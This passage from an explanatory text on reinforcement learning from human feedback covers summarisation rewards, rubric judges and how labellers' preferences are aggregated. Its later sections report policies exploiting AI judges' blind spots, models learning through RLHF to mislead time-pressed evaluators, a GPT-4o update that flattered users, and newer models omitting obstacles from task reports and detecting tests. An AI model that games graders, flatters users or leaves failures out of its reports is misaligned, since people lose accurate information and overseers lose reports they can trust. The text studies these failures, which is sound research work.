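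Lee and colleagues read the summaries and found that the two policies had different faults. The policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the writer's age. The one trained on AI labels wrote more run-on sentences, and several of its summaries ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post contained no such question. This last fault may not be specific to AI labels, since OpenAI's smaller reward model, trained on human choices, also favoured summaries with an unnecessary "What should I do?" at the end. In a blind rating of 70 examples, the two policies did not differ significantly in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

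AI labels may work less well on other tasks. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports that an AI labeller's choices agreed well with people's on some kinds of prompt but were notably deficient on others.

### What a comment adds

A choice between two summaries provides at most one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question, and leaves out the reason for the choice. In one Reddit post, a woman wonders whether to ask her boyfriend if he lied about visiting an old flame. A model's summary included only the question of whether she should ask her "committed boyfriend" about it. A person commented that the summary should drop "committed", which the post does not emphasise, and add that the visit was early in the relationship, that he had denied it when they were both drunk, and that he had lied before. The model's revision made all four changes. Teaching the same points through choices would take many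 pairs of summaries, each pair differing in only one of these respects.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, turned such comments into training data:

1. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, summarised a post.
2. A person wrote a comment on the summary.
3. InstructGPT read the post, the summary and the comment, and wrote 20 revisions.
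4. A program kept the revision closest in meaning to the comment. It measured closeness with embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.
5. GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, learned to imitate the chosen revisions.

After training on just 100 summaries revised using written comments, GPT-3 won 51% (±5) of comparisons with the summaries Reddit users had written for their own posts. Without this training, GPT-3 won 19%, and InstructGPT won 35%. Most of the improvement did not depend on the comments, since GPT-3 won 44% (±5) after training on InstructGPT's unrevised summaries of the same posts. The version trained on revisions beat that one in 57% (±5) of direct comparisons, so the comments probably helped a little. The researchers wrote the comments and judged the summaries themselves.

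A year later the same group repeated the experiment with 5,000 comments from paid annotators (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*). Each annotator described the most important shortcoming of one summary, chose between two others and wrote an ideal summary. People preferred the annotators' summaries to the Reddit users' own 72% of the time, so they were harder to beat than the Reddit summaries.

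Choosing the revision closest in meaning to the comment no longer worked, beating a random choice only 48% of the time. The researchers' own comments in 2022 had often described what the ideal summary would contain, so a good revision resembled the comment. The annotators' comments were more varied, and a complaint that a summary is too vague does not resemble any good summary. The researchers instead asked a language model, in five wordings, whether each revision was an improvement that addressed the comment. This beat a random choice 56% of the time, but choosing the longest revision did so 65% of the time.

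The table shows how often each method's summaries beat the new human ones, after training on 5,000 examples.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following model, no further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 imitating that model's summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 imitating human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 imitating revisions | 31.3% |
| GPT-3 imitating revisions, then best of 64 chosen by a reward model | 50.8% |

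(The last result comes from a separate evaluation.)

The revisions were better training data than the human summaries, although people rated the human summaries higher. Scheurer and colleagues found that GPT-3 already gave the revisions a higher probability, which may make them easier to learn from. They also trained a reward model on the annotators' choices between summaries and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the instruction-following model, which had no further training. This worked better than any method that only imitated text. The best result came from combining these comparisons with the written comments.

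The model also failed to act on many comments. Its revisions fixed the most important fault 31% of the time when it was told only to improve the summary, 50% when it also saw the comment, and 57% when the researchers selected the best of five revisions. Human summaries written from scratch avoided the fault 74% of the time. Smaller models could hardly use comments. When told to delete particular offensive words from a sentence, GPT-3 got the result exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the next largest version 8%. Written feedback therefore requires a model that can already follow it fairly well.

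### Rewarding faithfulness

A reward can also target a single fault, such as claims that the source does not support. A source entails a summary if everything in the summary follows from the source. Researchers had already built large general datasets for training models to recognise entailment, so a reward based on entailment needs no human judgements of summaries.

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used an entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters in place of a reward model. The policy's full reward was:

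R(x, y) = (1 − α) log P(x entails y) − α log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

The second part is the usual penalty for moving away from the supervised baseline, and α was 0.1 for the main policy. The logarithm in the first part is −0.11 if the classifier gives a summary a 90% chance of being entailed, and −2.3 if it gives a 10% chance.

They trained on XSum, a set of BBC articles that uses each article's opening sentence as the reference summary and the rest as the source. The opening sentence often includes facts that aren't in the rest of the article, so a model that imitates it learns to invent things. Three people rated each policy's summaries of 100 articles and were told to answer "no" for even a slight fault.

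| | Supervised baseline | With entailment reward | Reference summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 27.3% | 56.6% | 23.6% |
| Covers the important points | 61.6% | 78.0% | 62.6% |
| Concise | 35.0% | 61.0% | 30.3% |

The share of supported summaries doubled, and people thought the new summaries covered the important points better. ROUGE-1 fell from 45.3 to 41.8, but similarity to the reference summaries is a poor goal because people found fewer than a quarter of them supported.

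The policy did lose detail, and its summaries shrank from about 22 tokens to 18. Roit and colleagues also trained a second policy with a stronger penalty and looked at 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary changed during training. In 27 of them the policy had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something more general. One summary no longer mentioned that two people arrested after a boy's death were suspected of manslaughter. The raters' scores suggest that most of the lost details were minor, but a policy with only 220 million parameters went too far and learned to write summaries half as long as the references.

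The classifier also missed many errors. It accepted 95% of the main policy's summaries, but people found only 57% fully supported. In 39 of the 100 summaries, most raters found an unsupported claim, and in 28 of these the claim was a small addition such as a name, number or job title. One article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, but the summary called him the Irish ambassador. The classifier had accepted most of these additions, so the policy could not learn to avoid them from its feedback. The classifier may have relied on facts from its training instead of the article.

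On TL;DR, the classifier accepted 99.4% of the summaries from a policy trained this way and 94.6% of those from OpenAI's policy trained on human comparisons. The policy trained with the entailment reward also did better on a second automatic measure, which the researchers had not used in training. Its summaries averaged 27 tokens, compared with 37 for OpenAI's. The researchers did not ask people which summaries they preferred.

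A faithful summary can still omit what readers need, so recent systems combine faithfulness with other goals. Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, trained a model to summarise chat conversations. Their reward included similarity to the reference summary, a suitable length, and a score from another model, weighted 40% for key information, 30% for implied meaning, 20% for faithfulness and 10% for conciseness. Adding this score raised the share of supported claims from 69% to 84% and a preference score from 0.49 to 0.67, while ROUGE-1 fell by only one point. However, models measured both improvements, and the preference evaluator gave the human-written references only 0.50. The new summaries may be better than the references, or the evaluator may favour the same qualities as the model that scored summaries during training.

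Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, reward a summary for being useful. Their system reads a long text in pieces and keeps only a running summary, which another model later uses, for example to answer questions. The basic reward is:

log[q(answer | summary) / q(answer)]

Here q is the probability that a separate model gives to the correct answer. If the summary raises it from 10% to 60%, the reward is log 6, or about 1.8. Used alone, this reward encourages made-up content, because plausible text that points to the right answer scores well whether or not the source supports it. The researchers add a second reward for how much information each new summary carries about the previous summary and the passage just read. Their system did better than their baselines on factual grounding and usefulness, without any human preference labels.

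### Grading against written criteria

A reader can check a summary against its source, and a program can check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code, but much of what people ask of language models has no such test. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. One way to judge open-ended work is to break the judgement into a list of specific criteria, called a rubric, and have a model grade each answer against it.

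Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for medical and scientific questions. For each question, a language model wrote between 7 and 20 criteria, guided by a reference answer. It labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, which gave it a weight of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 or 0.9. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, then checked which criteria an answer met. The reward was:

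reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

For example, an invented rubric for the beach-date post from the 2020 project might have four criteria: the summary mentions a first date at the beach (essential), asks what to bring and do (important), does not suggest a recent break-up (pitfall) and has no unnecessary words (optional). The man's own summary fails only the third criterion, so its reward is 2.0/2.9, or 0.69. The model's summary fails only the fourth, because it includes "Thanks!", so its reward is 2.6/2.9, or 0.90.

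These numbers depend on fixed weights, which comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by giving the judge the whole rubric and letting it choose a single score from 1 to 10. They tested policies with 7 billion parameters on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
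|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The model's rubrics worked about as well as human ones, but only when the model had a good answer to work from. GPT-4o-mini also graded the final test, so a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have looked better than it was. A test on multiple-choice science questions avoids this problem, and on it training with rubrics raised accuracy by up to 7% relative to training on plain scores, a much smaller gain than on HealthBench.

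*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a language model to judge only the criteria that a program can't check exactly. The program checks a criterion by extracting the relevant part of an answer and comparing it with a known target.

### Do policies learn the judge's mistakes?

A policy trained on an AI judge's scores may learn to satisfy the judge's own preferences and exploit its blind spots instead of writing what people prefer. Swapping the order of two summaries removes position bias, but AI judges also tend to prefer the longer of two equally good answers, as *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) reports.

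One sign of the problem is that a policy scores much better with the judge used to train it than with another judge. *SUMFORU* (Feng and Jiang, 2025) trained a model to summarise product reviews for a particular kind of shopper, using a large Qwen model from Alibaba as the judge. The trained model's score for matching each shopper's priorities rose from 0.24 to 0.89 with that judge, but from 0.50 to 0.62 with an OpenAI model. Three people who ranked summaries for ten products also put the trained model first in most cases, so it had improved, but the training judge's scores probably overstated the gain.

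Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked the same problem during training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate open model from OpenAI, as a strong one. They checked both judges' decisions against those of three leading models from different companies. On medical answers from the untrained policy, the weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3% of criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%.

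Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly accepted by the judge were rejected by all three checking models. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the policy's apparent progress was false. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, even though the weak judge's scores kept rising. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

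The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims the answer only implied, or accepted a related point instead of the right one. A larger judge may therefore make fewer mistakes, but of the same kinds.

A better judge also cannot make up for a poor rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges using the rubric preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the original model, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the rubric's criteria rewarded an answer for including something, so the policy learned to include more.

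The researchers propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and calculate how likely it is to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. As the policy learns what the rubric asks for, the gap between the two probabilities shrinks. In all four training runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the checking models' scores and had a correlation with them between 0.91 and 0.97, while the training judge's own scores could not be used as such a warning.

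*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments that test inheritance more directly. In one, researchers gave judges eight known biases. Policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and took longer to exploit those less closely tied to the task. In another, policies exploited judges that scored answers without reasoning first, whatever the judges' size. Judges that did reason were harder to exploit, but the policies learned to write answers that fooled both these judges and the stronger model used to check the answers. This strategy had a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing test. Agreement between two AI judges is therefore weak evidence that a policy has improved, because both may make the same mistake.

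## From summaries to general assistants: what human approval misses

A labeller who doubts a summary of a Reddit post can check it against the post in a few minutes. Most requests to an AI assistant don't come with a text to check the answer against. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method it had developed on summaries to almost every kind of request. Researchers have since measured which errors people overlook when they approve an answer, and whether training on their approval makes such errors harder to notice.

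### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe how they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 labellers wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked answers from the resulting models. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and used PPO to train the policy against it, as they had done for summaries. The prompts were new, and most came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. Nearly half asked for new text (such as a story about a bear who befriends a seal), 12% asked general questions, 11% asked for ideas and only 4.2% asked for a summary.

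To save time, labellers ranked between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give six and nine give 36. Each answer appears in K − 1 of these comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by keeping the comparisons from each ranking together in one training step.

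Training on feedback also made the model worse at some standard tests, such as translating from French and answering questions about a passage. The researchers reduced this loss by adding a term to the training objective:

objective = average of {r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]} + γ × average of log π(original training text)

The first average is the reward minus the KL penalty, as for summaries. The second is higher when the policy still predicts GPT-3's original training text well, and γ sets its weight. Labellers liked the answers about as much with the second term as without it.

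InstructGPT with 175 billion parameters beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples. Even the version with 1.3 billion parameters beat the full-size GPT-3. Training on existing datasets of correct answers worked less well than training on feedback. GPT-3 models trained on two large public collections of language tasks beat the supervised baseline only 27% and 30% of the time, compared with 73% for InstructGPT. Such collections favour tasks that a program can mark, like classification and short questions, which made up only about 18% of what customers wanted.

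Labellers had a harder job than with summaries because they had to guess what a stranger wanted from a prompt. They skipped prompts that were too unclear. The researchers also changed their criteria for a good answer during the project. When a user asked for something harmful, they put helpfulness first in training, but told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

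Facts were harder to check too. Labellers found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's, but these figures cover only tasks that supply a source text, such as summarising or answering questions about a passage. They also include only the made-up information that labellers noticed.

### Factual errors and a confident tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how much different errors affect people's overall opinion of an answer. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to explanations from four language models and from human-written references. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten types of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A different group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked.

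The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted the overall rating from the errors. Refusals lowered the rating most. Factual errors and inconsistency (misrepresenting information in the request, such as the article to be summarised) lowered it much less. Four types of error had no measurable effect, but these occurred in fewer than 1% of outputs, so the experiment can't show whether people care about them.

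The low weight on factual errors could mean that people don't mind them or don't notice them. It could also come partly from noise, because unreliable labels make any effect look smaller. Agreement between crowdworkers was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

People also found it hard to judge one quality at a time. To check that crowdworkers were paying attention, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though being irrelevant doesn't make a statement false. A bad general impression apparently affected their judgement of the facts.

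In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested whether a good impression could keep crowdworkers from noticing errors. They told models to answer in either a cautious, uncertain style or an authoritative, persuasive one, and didn't show the crowdworkers these instructions. To estimate the true error rates, they carefully checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

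| Style requested | Factual errors, found by crowdworkers | Factual errors, found by researchers | Inconsistencies, found by crowdworkers | Inconsistencies, found by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As the answers became more assertive, the researchers found more factual errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. Crowdworkers reported about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did in ordinary answers, and less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. Complicated language had no clear effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

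The researchers' own rates are rough because 300 answers spread over five styles leave only about 60 for each. The way they combined votes may also have lowered the crowdworkers' figures. The first experiment used the most common of four judgements, so an error that only one person noticed did not count, and the second used a similar set-up. But the gap between the two groups on the assertive answers is too large for either problem to explain easily.

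Cautious answers received the lowest quality ratings, even though the researchers found the fewest factual errors in them. Across all answers, assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. A policy trained on such ratings could therefore raise its reward by sounding more certain. Hosking and colleagues found a hint of this in Llama 2, a Meta model trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, which was more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways. The evidence is consistent with Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models give lower scores to correct answers that express doubt.

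### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training a policy on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), affects people's judgement. The study used two tasks with known correct answers to test whether approval and correctness rose together.

In one task, the policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The wrong answer was the one that had tempted the most people in an earlier study. The researchers trained one policy with a reward model trained on human judgements of such arguments, and another with a general reward model trained on users' choices between chatbots. In the other task, the policy wrote computer programs. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for this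 task, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests. They chose this reward because people in their pilot study wrote only about two simple tests per program.

They then asked people to judge answers from before and after training, using 250 questions per task. The 35 people who judged answers to the reading questions had the passage and three minutes for each. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each and could run it. All earned more for correct judgements, and none knew which model had written an answer.

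| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Change in share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | +24.1 points |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | +23.5 points |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | +18.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. With the specialised reward model, people misjudged the trained policy's answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

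This is worse than ordinary overoptimisation. A reward model may give a high score to a summary that ends in "pls halp", but a labeller would reject it as soon as they saw it. Here the people checking the policy approved of its mistakes, so another round of their comparisons could have rewarded the same mistakes again.

This result depends heavily on the time limits. Three to five people had established the correct answers to the reading questions without a time limit, so careful readers could judge them. The passages were also about ten times as long as the longest Reddit posts in the 2020 project. The models had only 7 billion parameters and the researchers chose difficult questions, so the error rates are probably not typical of everyday use. Their rise after training matters more, because the questions and time limits were the same before and after.

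### Flattery and omission in released models

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its ChatGPT models, because the new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trained its models on several reward signals at once, and that this update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

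Users who rate answers know what they meant by their own questions, which InstructGPT's labellers had to infer. But the model may flatter the same users who rate it. OpenAI acknowledges that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

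OpenAI did not catch the problem in its checks before the release. The model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to earn them. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 about evaluating a model with the people whose judgements trained it.

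OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to test for flattery before each release and to let testers' doubts block a release even when the measurements looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also said that it planned to change its training methods and that one default personality could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

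Newer models have a related fault that is harder for users to see. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which can do long tasks on their own and then report on them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that the models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a missing file as an example of such an obstacle, and reports more of these omissions in two tests. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding tool, reduced them substantially. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls the fault "blocker deception".

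OpenAI's results do not show that training on human approval caused these omissions. But approval of the final report is a weak safeguard against them, because a reader who sees only the report has no reason to suspect anything is missing. The tests may also understate the problem, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects such evaluations to become more misleading over time.

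### The dispute over the method's value

Some alignment researchers had predicted that models would learn to win approval in this way, and they disagree about whether developing the method was a good idea. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a list of objections, includes one critic's view that a model trained this way will do anything that training has shown to win a person's approval, including misleading that person. The critic extends the objection to debate, a proposed successor in which AI models argue against each other and a person judges, because it too may reward the most convincing claim over the true one.

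Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had always expected simple versions to have problems, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of what an AI system does. But most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more ordinary reasons, so they had little interest in the deeper problem. Showing that the basic method worked made it possible to study how it fails. The work also produced components that more ambitious proposals need, most importantly a way to learn a reward from human judgements.

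Critics replied that the method had made AI products more useful and so had sped up the development of dangerous systems. In the comments on Christiano's post, one critic credited the method with most of ChatGPT's success, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano thought that a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had a similar effect, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how much language models had improved.

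The evidence on this point is mixed. Christiano had seen comparisons between two OpenAI models, one trained by imitation and one with reinforcement learning, that suggested a real but modest difference. But the imitation-trained model had apparently learned from outputs that human reviewers rated highly, so it also used human feedback. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved badly and which he guessed had not been trained with reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's 73% win rate over its supervised baseline suggests that the gain was more than modest, but it measures what labellers liked rather than what customers would pay for.

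The two sides were closer than they had seemed. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that figure and estimated that such an increase would bring very advanced AI forward by a week or two at most. The critic thought this money would do several times more harm than ordinary AI investment, though none of these numbers comes from a measurement.

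A second objection is that the method hides problems, because it trains a model to avoid behavior that looks bad but leaves faults that look fine. Christiano answered that researchers can still study models trained without it, and can also train a model with a weak supervisor and check the results with a stronger one. He expected this to produce realistic examples of models misleading their human supervisors. Wen and colleagues did nearly this a year later, with hurried evaluators as the weak supervisors and known answers as the stronger check. Their result supports both the critics' fear about approval and Christiano's claim that the method makes such failures easier to study.

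Other critics argued that a model trained only to predict human text is safer because it stays close to what people would write, while training on a reward moves it away from that. Christiano replied that most of the differences they described already appear when a model learns to imitate demonstrations, before any reinforcement learning. He suspected that the difference in safety between equally useful models was small, and said this needed testing.

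The hardest objection to Christiano's position is that every later step will fail in the same way, so the first step has little value. Christiano answered that almost all the arguments for failure apply only to systems beyond human level, and that it is unclear how far beyond they would have to be. He was also unconvinced by arguments that the method can't be fundamentally improved. He thinks it is completely open whether models will learn to deceive despite simple precautions, and that the existing arguments make such deception plausible but far from certain.

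### Flaws that better labelling could fix

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* summarises a 2023 survey of RLHF's flaws. The survey separates problems that developers could solve while keeping the method, such as careless mistakes, from limits that require other methods, such as tasks that people cannot judge. The summary also calls on companies to disclose more about how they train their models, so that outsiders can check for known risks.

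Better labelling has already fixed some flaws. Labellers in 2019 rewarded copied sentences, but those in 2020, who had more training and were paid by the hour, largely did not. To catch factual errors, Hosking and colleagues similarly recommend using a trained group of labellers with good incentives and having several people rate each answer. Another cheap improvement may be to have labellers check each answer for specific errors before rating it. Crowdworkers in their study who did this gave those errors more weight in the overall rating.

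Extra labellers help only if their judgements are combined well. If each labeller has a 20% chance of noticing a factual error, independently of the others, a majority of three will notice it only about 10% of the time, which is worse than one labeller alone. If a single report is enough to trigger a closer check, the chance of a check rises to 49%. Majority votes work well when most people are right, but here most people miss the error.

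Good incentives are not always enough either. Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators more for correct judgements, but training the model still made them worse at judging its output. More time would probably have helped, since unhurried readers had agreed on the correct answers, but it would have made every label more expensive. When a model's report omits an obstacle, such as a missing file, even a careful labeller needs to see the record of what the model did to find out about it.

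Flattery is a problem partly because of whose approval is counted. People who are not being flattered can usually recognise it, so OpenAI can test for it separately and give users' ratings less weight.

More careful labelling does not help when even an expert with plenty of time and all the records cannot tell whether an answer is right. Labellers then reward whatever seems right, and collecting more labels only trains the reward model to predict what seems right more accurately. Researchers have therefore tried giving labellers help from other models. Careful labelling also cannot settle what counts as a good answer when people want different things. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT learned the preferences of their labellers and of the researchers who instructed them, rather than human values in general.

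## When labellers want different things

A reward model is given the post and the two summaries, but usually not the identity of the labeller who chose between them. It gives each summary one score, as if all labellers shared a standard. If they don't, the score depends on how many labellers hold each view and on which summaries they compared.

### A 60% majority

Suppose that 60% of labellers always want a short summary that gives the topic, and 40% always want a full one that also gives the circumstances. Each post has one summary of each kind, both accurate, and nobody makes mistakes. The short summary then wins 60% of the comparisons. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that a reward model flexible enough to fit such data exactly will predict the share of votes that each summary received. Here, it would score the short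 summary higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The reward model's scores correctly reflect the 60/40 split among labellers, but the policy's summaries do not. With the penalty strength of 0.05 that OpenAI used in 2020, the best policy multiplies the baseline's odds of producing the short summary rather than the full one by about 3,300 (e^(0.405/0.05)). The 40% of labellers who prefer the full summary almost never get it, on any post.

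If the policy has no information about the reader, writing full summaries 40% of the time would give 52% of readers (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) the kind they want, compared with 60% if it always wrote short ones. It would need that information to do better than 60%.

Li and colleagues also prove that the pooled prediction is always further from the minority's preferences than from the majority's. The reward model predicts a 60% chance that any labeller will choose the short summary, but the true figures are 100% for the majority and 0% for the minority, so its errors are 40 and 60 percentage points. If the majority grew to 90%, the errors would be 10 and 90 points.

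*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of an even split between one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. The two answers get almost the same score, which satisfies neither user.

### Pooled choices as a Borda count

When there are more than two summaries to choose from, a reward model can rank the majority's favourite below another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what a reward model learns when choices depend on hidden context, meaning information the model isn't given, such as the labeller's identity. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, a model trained with the usual Bradley-Terry loss ranks outputs by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An output's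 Borda count is its average share of the votes against the other outputs.

The effect appears when the example includes a third summary, a padded version of the full one. The 60% rank the short summary first, the full one second and the padded one last, while the 40% rank them full, padded, short.

| Summary | Votes against short | Votes against full | Votes against padded | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
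| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Full | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Padded | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority of labellers prefer the short summary to each of the others, but the full one gets the highest score because every labeller prefers it to the padded one. When the loss is minimised, the full summary scores about 0.3 higher than the short one, so the reward model predicts that 58% of labellers would choose the full summary over the short one, when only 40% would.

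The full summary wins, and it is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But without the padded summary in the data, the short one would win, so the researchers' choice of which summaries to compare can determine whose preference the policy follows. Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for that choice.

Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A few users need that information to afford college. Each choice counts equally, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. They prove that no method using only such choices can always identify the output with the highest average benefit. They also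 warn that giving more weight to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

A Borda count can reward lying. If the 60% pretended to prefer the padded summary to the full one, the full summary's count would fall to 40% and the padded one's would rise to 50%, so the short summary would win. Labellers who are paid to follow instructions have little reason to do this, but users whose ratings shape a product might. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose charging people an amount that depends on their answers, set so that honesty is their best strategy.

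### Error, ambiguity and different purposes

Labellers can also disagree when they want the same thing. One of them may misread the post or choose in a hurry, especially when the summaries are about equally good. Or the instructions may not say what the summary is for, and labellers may guess differently. Labellers have different purposes only if they understand the task in the same way and still want different summaries.

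An agreement rate cannot separate these causes, but other evidence can help:

- Errors should often change when the same labeller sees the same pair again, and become rarer with more time.
- Ambiguity should shrink when the instructions state a purpose. In Kryściński and colleagues' study of news articles, giving annotators three questions to answer more than doubled the number of sentences they agreed on.
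- Different purposes should persist with clear instructions and enough time. They should also carry over from post to post, so that knowing who the labeller is helps to predict their next choice.

The last test can mislead because a labeller who always picks copied sentences to save time is as predictable as one who sincerely likes them. Discussion can help distinguish the two. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time after discussing a comparison, which suggests that few of their disagreements came from firm differences in purpose. But they worked on the same project, and people sometimes agree in a discussion without changing their minds.

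Siththaranjan and colleagues used a reward model that gives each output a range of scores, instead of a single score, to look for hidden disagreement. They tested it on Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot answers, half of which labellers had judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The share of the variation in scores that the text could explain was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The method detected that the labels followed two standards, even though the model was not given this information. However, random errors also widen the range, so a low share does not by itself show that people want different things.

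### Training on pairs that divide labellers

Developers often treat high agreement between labellers as a sign of good data. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. They kept only pairs that more than one person had judged, and measured agreement by how the votes divided. In one pair, about a road trip across the US, the summaries contained almost the same question and the votes split 11 to 11. In another, about dating a married man, one summary got all 22 votes. Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement depends heavily on the difference in quality between the two summaries.

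They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a mixture matching the original data, and a random selection. They trained a reward model with 13 billion parameters on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The model trained on the mixture was the most accurate and learned fastest, while the low-agreement model was clearly the worst.

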